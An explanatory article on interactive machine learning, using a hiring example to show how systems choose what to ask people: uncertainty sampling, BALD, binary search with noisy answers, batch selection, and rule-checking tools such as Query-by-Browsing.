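# Interactive machine learning: how systems question people about labels, rules and counterfactual examples

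## What is interactive machine learning, and what can the system ask a person?

Interactive machine learning is a way of training a computer model in short cycles, in which a person's answers update the model and the updated model influences what the person sees next. Most of the models are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, such as parts of a photograph into skin or background, or medical abstracts into relevant or irrelevant. The person needs to know the subject but not machine learning. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues name recommender systems as perhaps the most familiar case, since a "like" on Netflix or Pandora promptly changes what the service suggests next.

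### Learning from labelled items

For example, an expert might sort job applications into "invite" and "decline". In this simplified case, the software receives only each applicant's years of experience and test score out of 100. Each of the expert's decisions is a label, the category that a person or system assigns to an item. A learning algorithm uses the labelled applications to produce a model, which then labels applications the expert has not seen.

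Algorithms do this in very different ways. One that is simple enough to check by hand uses averages. Suppose the expert has invited two applicants, one with 8 years and 70 marks and one with 6 years and 90 marks, and has declined two others, one with 1 year and 40 marks and one with 3 years and 20 marks. The average is then 7 years and 80 marks for the invited applicants, and 2 years and 30 marks for the declined ones. Each applicant can be plotted as a point on a grid, with ten marks counting as much as one year. The model gives a new applicant the label of the nearer average.

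The distances also yield a confidence score. If $d_I$ is the distance to the invited average and $d_D$ the distance to the declined average, then

$$s = \frac{d_D}{d_I + d_D}$$

runs from 0 to 1. Above 0.5 the model's label is "invite", below 0.5 it is "decline", and confidence is lowest at 0.5 itself, where the applicant lies equally far from both averages. It is tempting to read a score of 0.8 as "right eight times out of ten". That reading holds only if somebody has compared the scores with real decisions and found that they match, and with four labels there is almost nothing to compare.

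### One cycle of question, answer and retraining

The pool (the unlabelled applications the system can choose from) holds four more applicants. The table gives their scores before and after one question.

| Applicant | Experience | Test score | $s$ before | $s$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 years | 80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| F | 2 years | 90 | 0.54 | (now labelled) |
| G | 3 years | 80 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
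| H | 1 year | 20 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

F's score is closest to 0.5, so the system asks the expert about F. The score slightly favours "invite", but the expert answers "decline" because two years of experience is too little. The system then retrains by recalculating the declined group's average. The group now has three members, and its average rises from 30 marks to 50 while its average experience stays at 2 years. This changes every remaining score. G switches from "invite" to "decline", although the expert has never looked at G. H is the clearest "decline" in the pool, but its score becomes less confident because F's high mark moved the declined average away from H. G's score is now closest to 0.5, so the system asks about G next.

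Training once on a finished dataset goes differently. Somebody collects and labels all the applications, a specialist chooses and tunes an algorithm, and the expert sees the result at the end. Amershi and colleagues describe a project of this kind, in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The biochemists criticised each grouping at a meeting ("these two should not be together"), the specialists adjusted their settings and recomputed, and everyone met again. The specialists grew frustrated enough to write new algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting. Amershi and colleagues characterise interactive updates as rapid, focused and incremental: the model changes at once, in one respect, and by a little. (The averaging model is not very focused, since one answer moved every score.)

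Dudley and Kristensson (2018) acknowledge in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* that a batch run over everything the user entered would reproduce the finished model's behaviour. But they argue that the process of refining the model prompts the user to supply those labels, which matters most when the user starts without a precise idea of the goal. However, Olsen notes in *Interactive Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk, that a user in a tight loop changes the distribution of the training data. In the hiring example, the labels are concentrated on borderline applicants, so the model's agreement with them is a poor guide to its accuracy across all applications. To measure that accuracy, the expert would have to label a separate random sample of applications.

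Answering a system's questions is also not the same as supervising it. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts "loop" as a fair word for this kind of training but notes that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. An expert who answers thirty questions about a pool of a thousand applications has not reviewed the system's decisions on the other 970.

### Crayons and the case for fast retraining

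Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University introduced the term to human-computer interaction research in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Ware and colleagues had already used it in a paper on building decision trees by hand. Fails and Olsen's tool, Crayons, let interface designers teach a computer to find things such as a hand in a camera image. The designer painted a few strokes of "skin" and "background" on a photograph. Crayons trained a classifier on the painted pixels and laid its classification of the whole image over the photograph, and the designer painted corrections over the mistakes.

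In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen write that retraining had to take one to three seconds for this to work as a design tool. Neural networks were too slow for that on the workstations of the day, so they chose decision trees, which sort items by a series of threshold tests. To save time, the algorithm tried only thresholds from the middle fifth of the values for each measurement. This made the learner weaker, but Fails and Olsen expected designers to make up the difference by correcting it faster.

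Fails and Olsen gave four tasks to five briefly trained users and timed how long each user took to reach 98% agreement with pixels that the researchers had classified by hand. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. They expected hand-programming to take days or months. Users who checked the results often, painting only a little each time, finished sooner than users who painted laboriously between checks. Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five users are too few for statistical significance.

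A second Crayons study, with ten users, compared two training algorithms on the skin task and found that people reached 97.5% agreement sooner with the slower one. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) draws attention to this result. Users needed about ten and a half minutes with the algorithm that fitted faster, but between three and four with the one that updated more slowly and generalised better to unpainted pixels. The study reports no confidence intervals, but the gap is roughly threefold whichever algorithm people used first. A short cycle saves time only if the model also learns enough from each correction, because total time depends on the number of cycles as well as their length.

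### Four kinds of question

Crayons displays its current classification and leaves the designer to find the errors, without asking an explicit question. Other systems do ask explicit questions, called queries, which come in four kinds.

The question *"Two years' experience and a test score of 90: invite or decline?"* is a request for a label. The system picks the item, and the person answers with one word. Training in which the system chooses the items to label is called active learning. The system picked F by uncertainty sampling, which means asking about the items on which the model is least confident.

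The system can propose a rule, a readable condition that assigns a label to every item meeting it. For example, it might ask, "Should we decline everyone with fewer than four years' experience?" One answer can settle dozens of applications. The system still starts the exchange, but the person may be able to do more than agree or disagree. In some versions of Query-by-Browsing, a tool that infers a database query from the rows a user accepts and rejects, the user can discard a rule or change its threshold.

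The system can challenge a label that a person has just given by showing a counterexample, an earlier case that conflicts with the new label. For example, it might say, *"You have declined an applicant with 6 years and 88 marks, but you invited one with 6 years and 90. Do you want to keep both answers?"* The person can then withdraw the new label, revise the old one, or keep both. This method is called skeptical learning, and Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) classify it under AI as critic in *Talking Back*.

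A system can ask about a counterfactual example, which it creates by changing one value in a real example. It might ask, "If applicant F had five years' experience instead of two, would you invite or decline?" This kind of question gives the system the most initiative, because it doesn't depend on what the pool contains. The answer can be unusually informative. The test score stays at 90, so if "decline" changes to "invite", the three extra years made the difference. The term "counterfactual" has no settled meaning, however. Dix and colleagues also use it for the similar earlier case that a system brings up in a challenge, and they liken the resulting exchange of labelled items to a conversation.

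### Active learning and machine teaching

In all four questions, the system decides at least part of what the person looks at. In machine teaching, the person chooses the examples instead, with the learner in mind. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) classifies approaches by who controls the learning process. The system has control in active learning, and the human expert has it in machine teaching. In interactive machine learning, the system and the person interact more closely.

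Learning a single cut-off shows most clearly how much the choice of examples can matter, and *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) works through this case. Suppose the expert invites everyone who scores 62 or more and ignores experience, and the system has to locate that cut-off to within one mark.

- A system that receives labels on randomly drawn applications has to wait for scores that happen to fall close to 62 on either side. To pin the cut-off down to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the scale takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels, as *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) states the result. One mark in a hundred means $\epsilon = 0.01$, hence something like a hundred labels.
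- An active learner can do a binary search. It asks about a score of 50, hears "decline", asks about 75, hears "invite", and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so the number of questions grows as $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$. Seven answers shrink a hundred marks to less than one.
- A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one half a mark below it with the label "decline" and one half a mark above it with the label "invite". The number stays at two however fine the precision.

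The comparison favours the teacher because it assumes error-free labels, a learner that puts its cut-off between the two examples and, most importantly, a teacher who knows the cut-off is 62. An expert who knew that could type it in. People who sort applications by judgement usually could not state their own cut-off, and the binary search does not require them to. But it does require an application at each score the system asks about, and a real pool may not contain one.

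"Machine teaching" has a second, looser meaning. In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) use the term for a discipline focused on making teachers effective, whereas machine learning focuses on making learners accurate. They want to let far more people build models, and their definition doesn't require the teacher to know the answer in advance.

Researchers disagree somewhat about where interactive machine learning belongs between these neighbours. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, define it as an active technique and trace it to 1980s work on learning through queries. Dudley and Kristensson distinguish it from active learning because they see the user as the main driver; the system may suggest items, but the user's own choices must count too. Sporring, probably more usefully, asks who makes each choice instead of classifying whole applications.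 In a tool for correcting medical images, the software may pick the view while the doctor picks the spot to mark. A hiring tool could likewise choose which applicant to ask about and still let the expert open any file and relabel it.

Leaving the expert that freedom is useful in practice. Amershi and colleagues report a study in which people taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but people found its constant questions annoying, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching.

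### Four problems for the interface

Dudley and Kristensson reviewed interactive systems for text, images, sound, gesture and tabular data, and identified four difficulties that a designer has to handle.

People are imprecise and inconsistent. The expert may decline an applicant on Monday and invite a nearly identical one on Thursday. If users don't notice their own lapses, they blame the system for the resulting poor model.

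A person's input also does not always show what they meant. If the expert declined F because of a careless covering letter, the software would still learn something about experience and test scores, because those are the only facts it has. A lack of input is even harder to interpret. ReGroup, a tool for assembling groups of contacts on a social network, treats a contact whom the user skips as a negative example, but Dudley and Kristensson warn that an item left out of a category is not necessarily a counterexample.

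A model's responses are also harder to predict than ordinary software's. Someone who changes a cell in a spreadsheet knows what else will change, but the expert who declined F had no reason to expect H's score to move. Dudley and Kristensson compare the experience to steering a heavy object whose inertia varies, where some pushes have no visible effect and changing course takes a series of them. They recommend showing how uncertain the model is so that users know what to expect of it.

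Finally, training has no natural end, unlike a drawing of a machine part, which is complete once every dimension is specified. People can always give a classifier another label, and perfect accuracy may be neither possible nor desirable. Users who see a numerical measure of the model's performance tend to focus on raising it. When researchers added a plot of model reliability to CueFlik, an image-search tool that learns categories such as "scenic" from examples, people began to treat raising the plotted value as their main goal.

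## Which items should the system ask a person to label?

In the hiring example, the system asked about applicant F because F's score was closest to 0.5. When there are only two labels, the item with the score closest to 0.5 is always the one the system is least confident about. With three or more labels, there are several reasonable measures of confidence, and they can lead the system to ask about different items.

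### Three measures of uncertainty

Suppose the expert adds a third label, "waiting list", and the model gives each applicant a probability for each label. Let $p_1$ be the highest of the three probabilities and $p_2$ the second highest. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes three common scores:

- Least confidence is $1 - p_1$, the model's own estimate of the chance that its top label is wrong. The system asks about the item with the highest value.
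- Margin is $p_1 - p_2$, the gap between the top two labels. The system asks about the item with the lowest value.
- Entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the labels. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and about 1.58 when three labels share it equally. The system asks about the item with the highest value.

| Applicant | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
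|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 1.07 |
| K | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.10 | **1.57** |

Margin selects J, while entropy and least confidence select K. The model gives one label for J almost no probability and the other two similar probabilities, whereas it has hardly narrowed down the labels for K. Settles suggests entropy when the goal is accurate probabilities, and margin or least confidence when the goal is fewer wrong labels, since an answer about J would help the model tell two specific labels apart. Experiments comparing the three scores have given mixed results. When there are only two possible labels, all three always select the same item.

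Names for uncertainty measures are not standard. *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (Teso and Vergari, 2022) defines "margin" as $1 - p_1$, which Settles calls "least confidence". Readers have to check the formulas before comparing two papers on "margin sampling".

### Binary search through a pool

A binary search works even when some scores have no applicant, as long as the system sorts the pool by score and asks about the middle remaining applicant each time.

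Suppose 1,000 applicants are sorted from the lowest test score to the highest, and an expert declines everyone up to some point, invites everyone after it and never makes a mistake. The cut-off can lie in 1,001 places, counting the two ends. Asking each time about the middle undecided applicant, which is called binary search, rules out about half of the remaining places. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten labels are enough to infer the other 990. Ten labels on randomly chosen applicants would leave roughly 180 undecided if the cut-off is near the middle. The advantage grows with the size of the problem. Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning* that where random selection needs a million labels, binary search needs about 20.

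This depends on the applicants having a natural order. Nowak's *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) studies a version that works without one. The system keeps a list of candidate models and asks about the item on which their predictions split most evenly between the two labels. With a single cut-off, some item always splits the models about in half, but there may be no such item when the boundary weighs experience against marks. Settles reports that in the worst case, learning this kind of boundary (a linear classifier) takes as many labels as random selection.

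Choosing which items to label also helps less when no candidate model fits the expert's decisions perfectly. If the best available model is wrong on a fraction $\nu$ of applicants, and the system must come within $\epsilon$ of that error rate, Dasgupta shows that some problems require a number of labels proportional to $\nu^2/\epsilon^2$ however the system chooses them, compared with $\nu/\epsilon^2$ for random selection. When the best model is wrong 10% of the time and $\epsilon$ is much smaller than that, good selection reduces the number of labels by a factor of about ten, which is useful but far less than a reduction from a million labels to 20.

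### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the true cut-off lies between applicants 620 and 621. The system first asks about applicant 500, and the expert, who should say "decline", says "invite" by mistake. The search discards every cut-off above applicant 500. It then asks about applicants 250, 375, 437 and so on up to 499, and the expert correctly declines all nine. The search ends with the cut-off just below applicant 500, and the model invites 121 people whom the expert would have declined. None of the nine correct answers contradicts the wrong one, and the only hint of trouble is that all nine are the same. If the expert had instead made the mistake on the tenth question, the cut-off would have been off by only one applicant.

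One remedy is to repeat questions. If each of the expert's answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a ten-question search has a 65% chance of including at least one error. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 8%, but requires 50 answers.

Nowak shows that reweighting the candidate cut-offs is more efficient than discarding them. Every possible cut-off starts with the same weight. After each answer, the system multiplies the weight of the cut-offs that agree with the answer by, say, 0.8 and the weight of those that conflict with it by 0.2, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The system then asks about the applicant who divides the total weight in half. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein's work on sending numbers over a noisy channel.

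In the example, the mistaken "invite" leaves the cut-offs above applicant 500 with 20% of the weight. The system next asks about applicants near positions 312 and 430. The expert declines both, which raises the weight above 500 to 32% and then to 51%. The system then asks about an applicant just above position 500, in the part of the pool that ordinary binary search had ruled out.

Both remedies assume that errors are independent. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) contrasts this with persistent noise, where repeating a question always produces the same answer. An expert who misunderstands a foreign qualification will probably misunderstand it all five times. Persistent noise should affect reweighting less than repetition, at least early on, because reweighting spreads its questions over different applicants. But any search for a cut-off ends up asking about borderline cases, where people's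 answers are likely to be least reliable.

### Uncertainty that more labels would remove

Two applicants can both have a score of 0.5 for different reasons. Nobody resembling applicant L has a label yet, so the model has no similar examples on which to base the score. Applicant M has the same experience and marks as twenty labelled applicants, of whom the expert invited ten and declined ten after reading their covering letters. A label for L would therefore be more informative than one more label for somebody like M, which would change the model very little.

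Researchers call the uncertainty about L epistemic, because more data would reduce it, and the uncertainty about M aleatoric, because it comes from ambiguity in the item itself. Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the information the model receives. If the software received the covering letters, M might stop being ambiguous. Least confidence, margin and entropy all score L and M as equally worth asking about, because they use only the final probabilities.

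Query by committee separates the two by training several models on the labels collected so far, for example each on a different random subset. The system then asks about the items on which the models disagree. This extends the idea behind binary search, where half the remaining cut-offs put the middle applicant on one side and half on the other. Settles reports that committees of two or three models have worked well in practice.

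Counting votes is the simplest way to measure disagreement, but it doesn't capture how confident each model is. If one model gives an applicant a 0.51 chance of "invite" and another gives 0.49, their votes differ even though their predictions are nearly identical.

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced, uses the probabilities instead. With $n$ models, where $p_m$ stands for the probabilities from model $m$ and $H$ for entropy, a common approximation is

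$$\text{BALD} = H\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} p_m\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} H[p_m].$$

The first term is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, which represents total uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which represents ambiguity. The difference is large when each model is confident but the models contradict each other, which *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), a study of galaxy classification, calls "confident disagreement".

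| Applicant | Chance of "invite" from two models | Total | Ambiguity | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | **0.71** |
| M | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two models at 0.51 and 0.49 would get a BALD score of about 0.0003, although they would disagree completely if only their votes were counted. Training many large neural networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers often run one network several times, randomly switching off different parts each time, and treat the runs as committee members.

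*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the BALD formula as standard for active learning, and *BALD-SAM* (2026) applies it to interactive image segmentation, where the system has to decide which spot in a picture to ask about.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that BALD is only an estimate of reducible uncertainty, the amount by which a model's predictive uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate. The second term of the formula is the ambiguity as estimated by the current models, and that estimate may be badly wrong when they have been trained on only a few labels. The paper suggests that BALD is useful instead because it approximates how much the next label would narrow down the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

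Even that may be the wrong target, since the expert wants correct decisions about applicants, not knowledge of the parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD ignores which inputs the model will have to handle. Labelling an applicant with 45 years' experience might reveal a lot about the parameters but nothing useful about the other 999 applicants. A more direct method is to retrain the model with each of the two possible labels for every applicant, then ask about the one whose label should leave the fewest errors across the pool. Settles says this approach usually takes the most computation. A pool of 1,000 applicants with two possible labels would need 2,000 retrainings before each question.

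Two papers report further problems with separating ambiguity from reducible uncertainty. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) report in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the two quantities are highly correlated in practice and that reducible uncertainty shrinks as models get larger. They trace some of this to the arithmetic. With a finite committee, some combinations of the two values cannot occur, and when the models are highly confident, ambiguity always exceeds reducible uncertainty. Larger committees lessen the problem. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimates of reducible uncertainty do little better than chance when items really are ambiguous, which is a serious limitation because such items are the reason for separating the two quantities.

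### Avoiding near-duplicates

Systems built on neural networks usually request labels in batches, because retraining after every answer would take too long. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the usual way to fill a batch with BALD is to take the items with the highest individual scores. If ten applicants have nearly identical files and one scores highly, the others do too, so the expert labels nearly the same case ten times.

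Core-Set avoids this by ignoring uncertainty and choosing items so that every unlabelled item has a labelled one nearby. In the four-applicant pool, once the expert has labelled F, applicants E and G each lie 1.4 units from their nearest labelled neighbour (one unit is ten marks or one year), and H lies 2 units away. Core-Set therefore chooses H, whereas uncertainty sampling chose G. Covering the pool this way protects against blind spots, but it can ask for labels on items that the model already gets right.

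BADGE combines the two aims. For each unlabelled item, it assumes the model's predicted label is correct and calculates a vector describing how training on that label would adjust the network's last layer. The vector is longer when the model is less certain. With two labels and otherwise similar items, a prediction with probability 0.5 produces a vector ten times as long as one with probability 0.95. The vector's direction reflects what the model would learn. BADGE then picks items one at a time, at random, favouring those whose vectors lie far from the vectors it has already picked. Near-duplicates have almost the same vector, so after picking one, BADGE is unlikely to pick the others. It also picks few items with confident predictions, because their vectors are all short and so lie close together near zero.

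### Three ways selection fails

Uncertainty sampling works only if the model is less confident about inputs unlike its training data. *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020) considers a phone assistant that learns to recognise where its user is by occasionally asking, while the user keeps visiting new kinds of places. An earlier system for this task used random forests, which combine many decision trees and can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs. Such a model may classify a new gym as "office" with high confidence and never ask. In the paper's experiments, this happened often when new categories appeared late.

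Bontempelli and colleagues replaced the forest with Gaussian processes, a type of model whose uncertainty is guaranteed to grow with distance from the labelled examples. They also added randomness to the choice of whether to ask, so that the system would not rely too heavily on its model in the early rounds. Neural networks can fail in the same way. Teso and Vergari note that studies have repeatedly found the probabilities from these networks' usual output layers to be poorly calibrated.

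A poor first model can also lead the system to keep asking about the wrong items. Dasgupta's example, put in terms of hiring, has four groups of applicants ordered by test score. The expert declines the lowest 45% and invites the next 5%, who are career changers. In the 5% after that, the expert declines the lower half and invites the upper half. The top 45% are all invited. The model can use only a single cut-off score. If the system starts with four random labels, there is about a two-in-three chance that they all come from the two large groups. The first cut-off then falls in the third group, and every later question is about applicants in that group. The system settles on a cut-off in the middle of the group and wrongly declines all the career changers, an error of 5%. A cut-off just below the career changers would have an error of only 2.5%, but the system will never find it, however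 many questions it asks, because the model is confident about the career changers and so the system never asks about them.

Dasgupta describes a solution in which the system keeps every cut-off that is still plausible and asks about any applicant whom two of them would classify differently. After four labels from the outer groups, the plausible cut-offs fall on both sides of the career changers, so the system asks about that group. Mixing in some random questions is a safeguard that takes less work. A random sample of 100 applicants, which the expert would need anyway to measure accuracy, would contain about five career changers.

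Some uncertain items stay uncertain even after a person labels them. The averaging model tends to ask about outliers. For example, an applicant with 30 years' experience and 80 marks is so far from both averages that the two distances are similar, and the score is 0.55. Settles recommends multiplying an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, which makes the system less likely to ask about outliers.

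That correction is little help when the outliers form large groups. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs (*Mind Your Outliers!*, 2021). They tested eight selection methods, including least confidence, entropy, BALD and three versions of Core-Set, with five models on four datasets, using existing labels in place of a human annotator. The methods did about as well as random selection or worse, even when the researchers limited the task to 20 possible answers or started with half the pool already labelled.

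To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave to each question's correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability started low and stayed low. They inspected 100 such questions from two of the datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some required outside knowledge, several steps of reasoning or reading text in the image. Others had more than one right answer, like "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things. The selection methods picked these questions early and in large numbers. BALD did too, because the committee members disagreed about questions that none of them could learn to answer.

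When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly questions of this kind, the same methods needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. This is good evidence about the cause, but it doesn't give practitioners a remedy, because identifying the questions to remove took a model trained on all the labels. The experiment also used 2021 models. Current models routinely read text in photographs, so many of those questions would now be learnable, though questions with several correct answers are still ambiguous.

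### Getting a confidence score from a language model

A language model can label text without any training on the task, but the system must still identify which labels are least reliable. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Next Generation Active Learning*, group the available methods into three. The system can ask the model to state its confidence, repeat the same question and measure how often the answers agree, or read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, if they are accessible. None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. Agreement in particular can mislead, because a model may repeat the same mistake every time.

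Qi and colleagues combine the last two methods across five small language models. Each model labels an item several times, and the system records both the model's scores for each label and how often it chose that label. For news articles in four categories, this gives 40 numbers per article. A small additional model learns to turn these numbers into one label. It starts with only 50 correctly labelled articles, then adds unlabelled ones that it can already classify with high confidence.

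In this design, a separate, smaller classifier chooses the questions using the ordinary selection scores, and the language models answer them. When the classifier's prediction conflicts with a label, the system gives that label less weight in training. Qi and colleagues report results comparable to human labelling on four text datasets. All four are well-known public benchmarks that may have been in the language models' training data, so the confidence scores could be less dependable on an employer's private files.

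*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that there is no tractable way to estimate BALD for models of this size. It mainly uses a variance instead, which measures how much the probability of a label varies from one plausible model to another. For applicants L and M, the variances would be 0.20 and 0, which ranks them in the same order as their BALD scores. Computing the variance still requires several models, because asking one model the same question repeatedly only shows how much that model's answers vary.

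### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers also train language models on preferences. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. The system must choose which pairs of answers to have compared, and BALD applies directly to this choice. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses BALD to learn how a decision-maker weighs competing goals. It asks about the pair for which plausible weightings confidently predict different winners.

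For language models, the evidence so far is discouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs of answers with pairs chosen by a two-step method, using the same number of comparisons for each. The method first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then takes the pairs with the largest gap between the two answers in the reward that the model implicitly assigns them. The second step favours pairs on which the model already leans clearly one way, so this is not pure uncertainty sampling. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or better at following instructions, and measured how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

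Selection gave little or no consistent improvement in that win rate, and with some judges it did worse than random choice. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the current model has just written all the answers, so nearly any pair is relevant to training. In the search for a cut-off among 1,000 applicants, by contrast, most random labels add nothing.

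Selection did help with stability. When the smaller Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. The difference between random and selected pairs was much smaller for the two stronger models tested on the same task.

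The study covers one selection method, and all the judges were models. With human judges, the extra computing time would matter less because people's time would be the main expense. But selection would then have to make each comparison more useful, and in these experiments it generally did not.

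## When can a person check a learned rule instead of labelling items one by one?

An expert can settle many items with one answer about a rule, rather than one item per label, however well the system chooses the items. But a rule is harder to judge than a single item because it also decides cases the expert has never looked at. Checking rules saves work only if the expert can judge them quickly and the wrongly approved ones do little damage.

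### Query-by-Browsing

Query-by-Browsing lets people obtain a database query without writing one. Dix and Patrick designed it as an alternative to Query-by-Example, in which the user fills in a template with conditions such as "Department = Accounts" and "Salary > 15000". In *Query by Browsing* (1994), they object that Query-by-Example is not really "by example", because the user still has to formulate the conditions and predict which records those conditions will select.

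In Query-by-Browsing, the user starts from a list of all the records, ticks a few wanted ones and puts a cross against a few unwanted ones. The system infers a query that fits these marks. It highlights every record the query selects and shows the query itself as text. The user can then do one of four things:

- Accept the query, which reduces the list to the selected records.
- Ignore it and keep marking records, after which the system may propose something else.
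- Reject it by pressing "no".
- Press "yes, but" and say whether the query selects too many records or too few. After "too many", the user adds crosses among the highlighted records and the system tightens the query. After "too few", the user adds ticks and the system loosens it.

The system infers the query with a variant of ID3, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from the top down. Dix and Patrick illustrate it with six bank customers. The user ticks McCawber (£101 overdrawn, with a limit of £100) and Maxwell (£7,329 overdrawn, with a limit of £5,000), and crosses the other four. The algorithm first looks for a single test that separates the two groups, and finds that both ticked customers, and no others, have the title "Mr". If the designers forbid it to use titles, it takes the best imperfect test, whether the balance is below the overdraft limit. That selects McCawber, Maxwell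 and Green, who is £15 overdrawn with no overdraft allowance. A second test, whether the customer is at least £100 overdrawn, removes Green.

The "Mr" query would highlight exactly the right two customers, so the user could find the fault only by reading the query's text. Similarly, Dix and Patrick note that the highlighting may look identical whether the query selects salaries above 15,000 or above 15,500. Inspecting every record would not show which threshold is right if the query will run again on new data. The highlighting also helps the user understand the text, since people often misread conditions that contain "not" or a double negative, and a glance at a few familiar records shows which reading is right. Checking a rule this way requires a model that can be converted into a readable query, which is why Dix and Patrick ruled out neural networks as the main method.

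Rejecting a query proved harder to design for than accepting one, because a rejection doesn't show what is wrong with the query. The prototype never shows the rejected query again, but its algorithm keeps producing the same tree until a new mark contradicts it. The user may therefore mark several more records and get no response. Dix and Patrick suggest leaving the faulty highlighting on screen, so that the user can see which records to correct, or making the algorithm slightly random, so that it may produce a different tree that fits the same marks. They also suggest having the system put question marks beside records whose classification is uncertain, which would add active learning to a tool where the user otherwise picks the examples.

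In 1994, letting users edit the query was only a proposal. If the system has guessed a threshold of £1,500 and the user wants £1,550, typing the number is easier than hunting for records that force the change. The system would then have to keep the user's edit when it next retrains. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a version in which users can also indicate which data matter. They can mark a whole column as important or ignored, or a single cell as important or unimportant for that one record. The algorithm leaves out ignored columns and raises the scores of tests on important ones. A mark on a cell has little effect near the top of the decision tree, where that record is one among many, and more effect further down. In Dix's example, the system stopped using the name "Tom" in its query once the user marked that cell as unimportant, but the algorithm cannot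 always follow such preferences.

Dix and Patrick assume that people need much less knowledge to recognise a correct query than to write one. This is plausible for a query with two conditions, but they describe a prototype and its difficulties without measuring how often users notice a wrong query.

### Decision trees that people build by hand

People can also write the rules themselves while the system only displays the data. Malcolm Ware and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2001). Their tool shows the labelled records as a scatter plot of any two attributes. The user draws a polygon around a group of points, and the decision tree then tests whether a record falls inside or outside it. The user then repeats this within each branch. The user can also hand any branch over to a learning algorithm, as Ware explains in *userClassifier*.

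Users often built good classifiers this way, even when they knew nothing about the subject, and some of these classifiers competed with the best learning algorithms of the time. Users did well when a few attributes were enough for good predictions. The algorithms did better when many attributes interacted, because a plot of two attributes cannot show a pattern that involves five. Ware and colleagues also constructed an artificial problem in which a user with relevant knowledge built a much more accurate model than the algorithms did.

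Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel (2022), in *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning*, point out that the study had only five participants. They add that a later evaluation, with 50 students who had studied machine learning and decision trees for seven weeks, confirmed several of the tool's limitations. Their own tool draws each attribute as a vertical axis and each record as a line crossing all the axes. To display a rule, it ends each line at the first condition the record fails, so the user can see how many records each condition removes. It also suggests where to split the data, and the user can accept or adjust the suggestion.

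A user study of The Knowledge Factory, a system that combines rules from experts with rules from a learning algorithm, provides some support for sharing the work in this way. According to the study's abstract, listed on a bibliography page titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, the combination made the finished rules more accurate and shortened development, and users rated it less difficult than working without machine learning.

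### Proposing a whole rule and asking for a counterexample

Angluin (1988) gave this kind of exchange a mathematical form in *Queries and Concept Learning*. A learner has to identify an unknown set, such as the applicants an expert would invite, by asking fixed types of questions. A membership query requests a label by asking whether one item belongs to the set. An equivalence query proposes a complete rule, which the teacher either accepts or answers with a counterexample, an item that the rule gets wrong.

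In Angluin's example, a learner is working out which poker hands beat which, and might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can refute this with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, because the rule predicts that the twos win, but they lose. The teacher could instead choose a hand with no pair that wins on its high card, which the rule misses. A yes-or-no verdict on the rule would not show the learner either error.

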